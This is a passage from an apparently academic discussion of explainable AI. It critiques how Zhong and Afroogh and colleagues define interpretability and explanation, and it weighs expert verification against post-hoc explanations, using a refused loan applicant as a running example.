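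Zhong sorts earlier work into three positions. Some authors treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, others think that explainable models are interpretable by default, and a third group uses the words interchangeably. If interpretability is a prerequisite, every explainable model must be interpretable, so the first position implies the second, which Gilpin and colleagues also hold. Zhong nevertheless presents the two as opposites. The opposite claim is that every interpretable model is explainable, which Zhong also attributes to the first group.

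The practical part of Zhong's proposal, which depends less on the definitions, is to record the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim in an explanation. For the claim that a savings score of 4 would have been enough, the source is a query to the lender's model and the assumption is that income stays at 3. If an explanation claimed that the lender refused her because of unstable employment, the record would show no source in the model for that claim. Zhong applied the scheme to many kinds of explanation, but nobody has yet tested whether independent analysts would fill in the records in the same way. Zhong also accepts that a complete record does not make an explanation correct or useful.

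Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, prefer to move away from post-hoc explanation as a way to build users' trust. They offer a glossary for their own paper and do not claim that others should adopt it. In their view, an explanation attempt is meant to make a model's decisions understandable to end users, while an interpretation attempt is meant to discover how the model actually works internally. Yet they define mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, as an "explanation attempt".

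They also argue that if a second model were completely faithful to a black box, the black box would already be interpretable and need no explanation, while a less faithful model may mislead its users. The first claim confuses behaviour with mechanism. The one-sentence rule matches every decision of the network with a million cancelling pairs, but it does not make the network's workings easier to follow. The rule could still help the applicant, although the lender would have little reason to keep the network once it had the rule.

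Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations with verification by domain experts, who would check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This could give a hospital better grounds for relying on a diagnostic model than a persuasive heatmap would. It would help the refused applicant less, because even with proof that the lender's model predicts repayment well, she would not know which score to raise.
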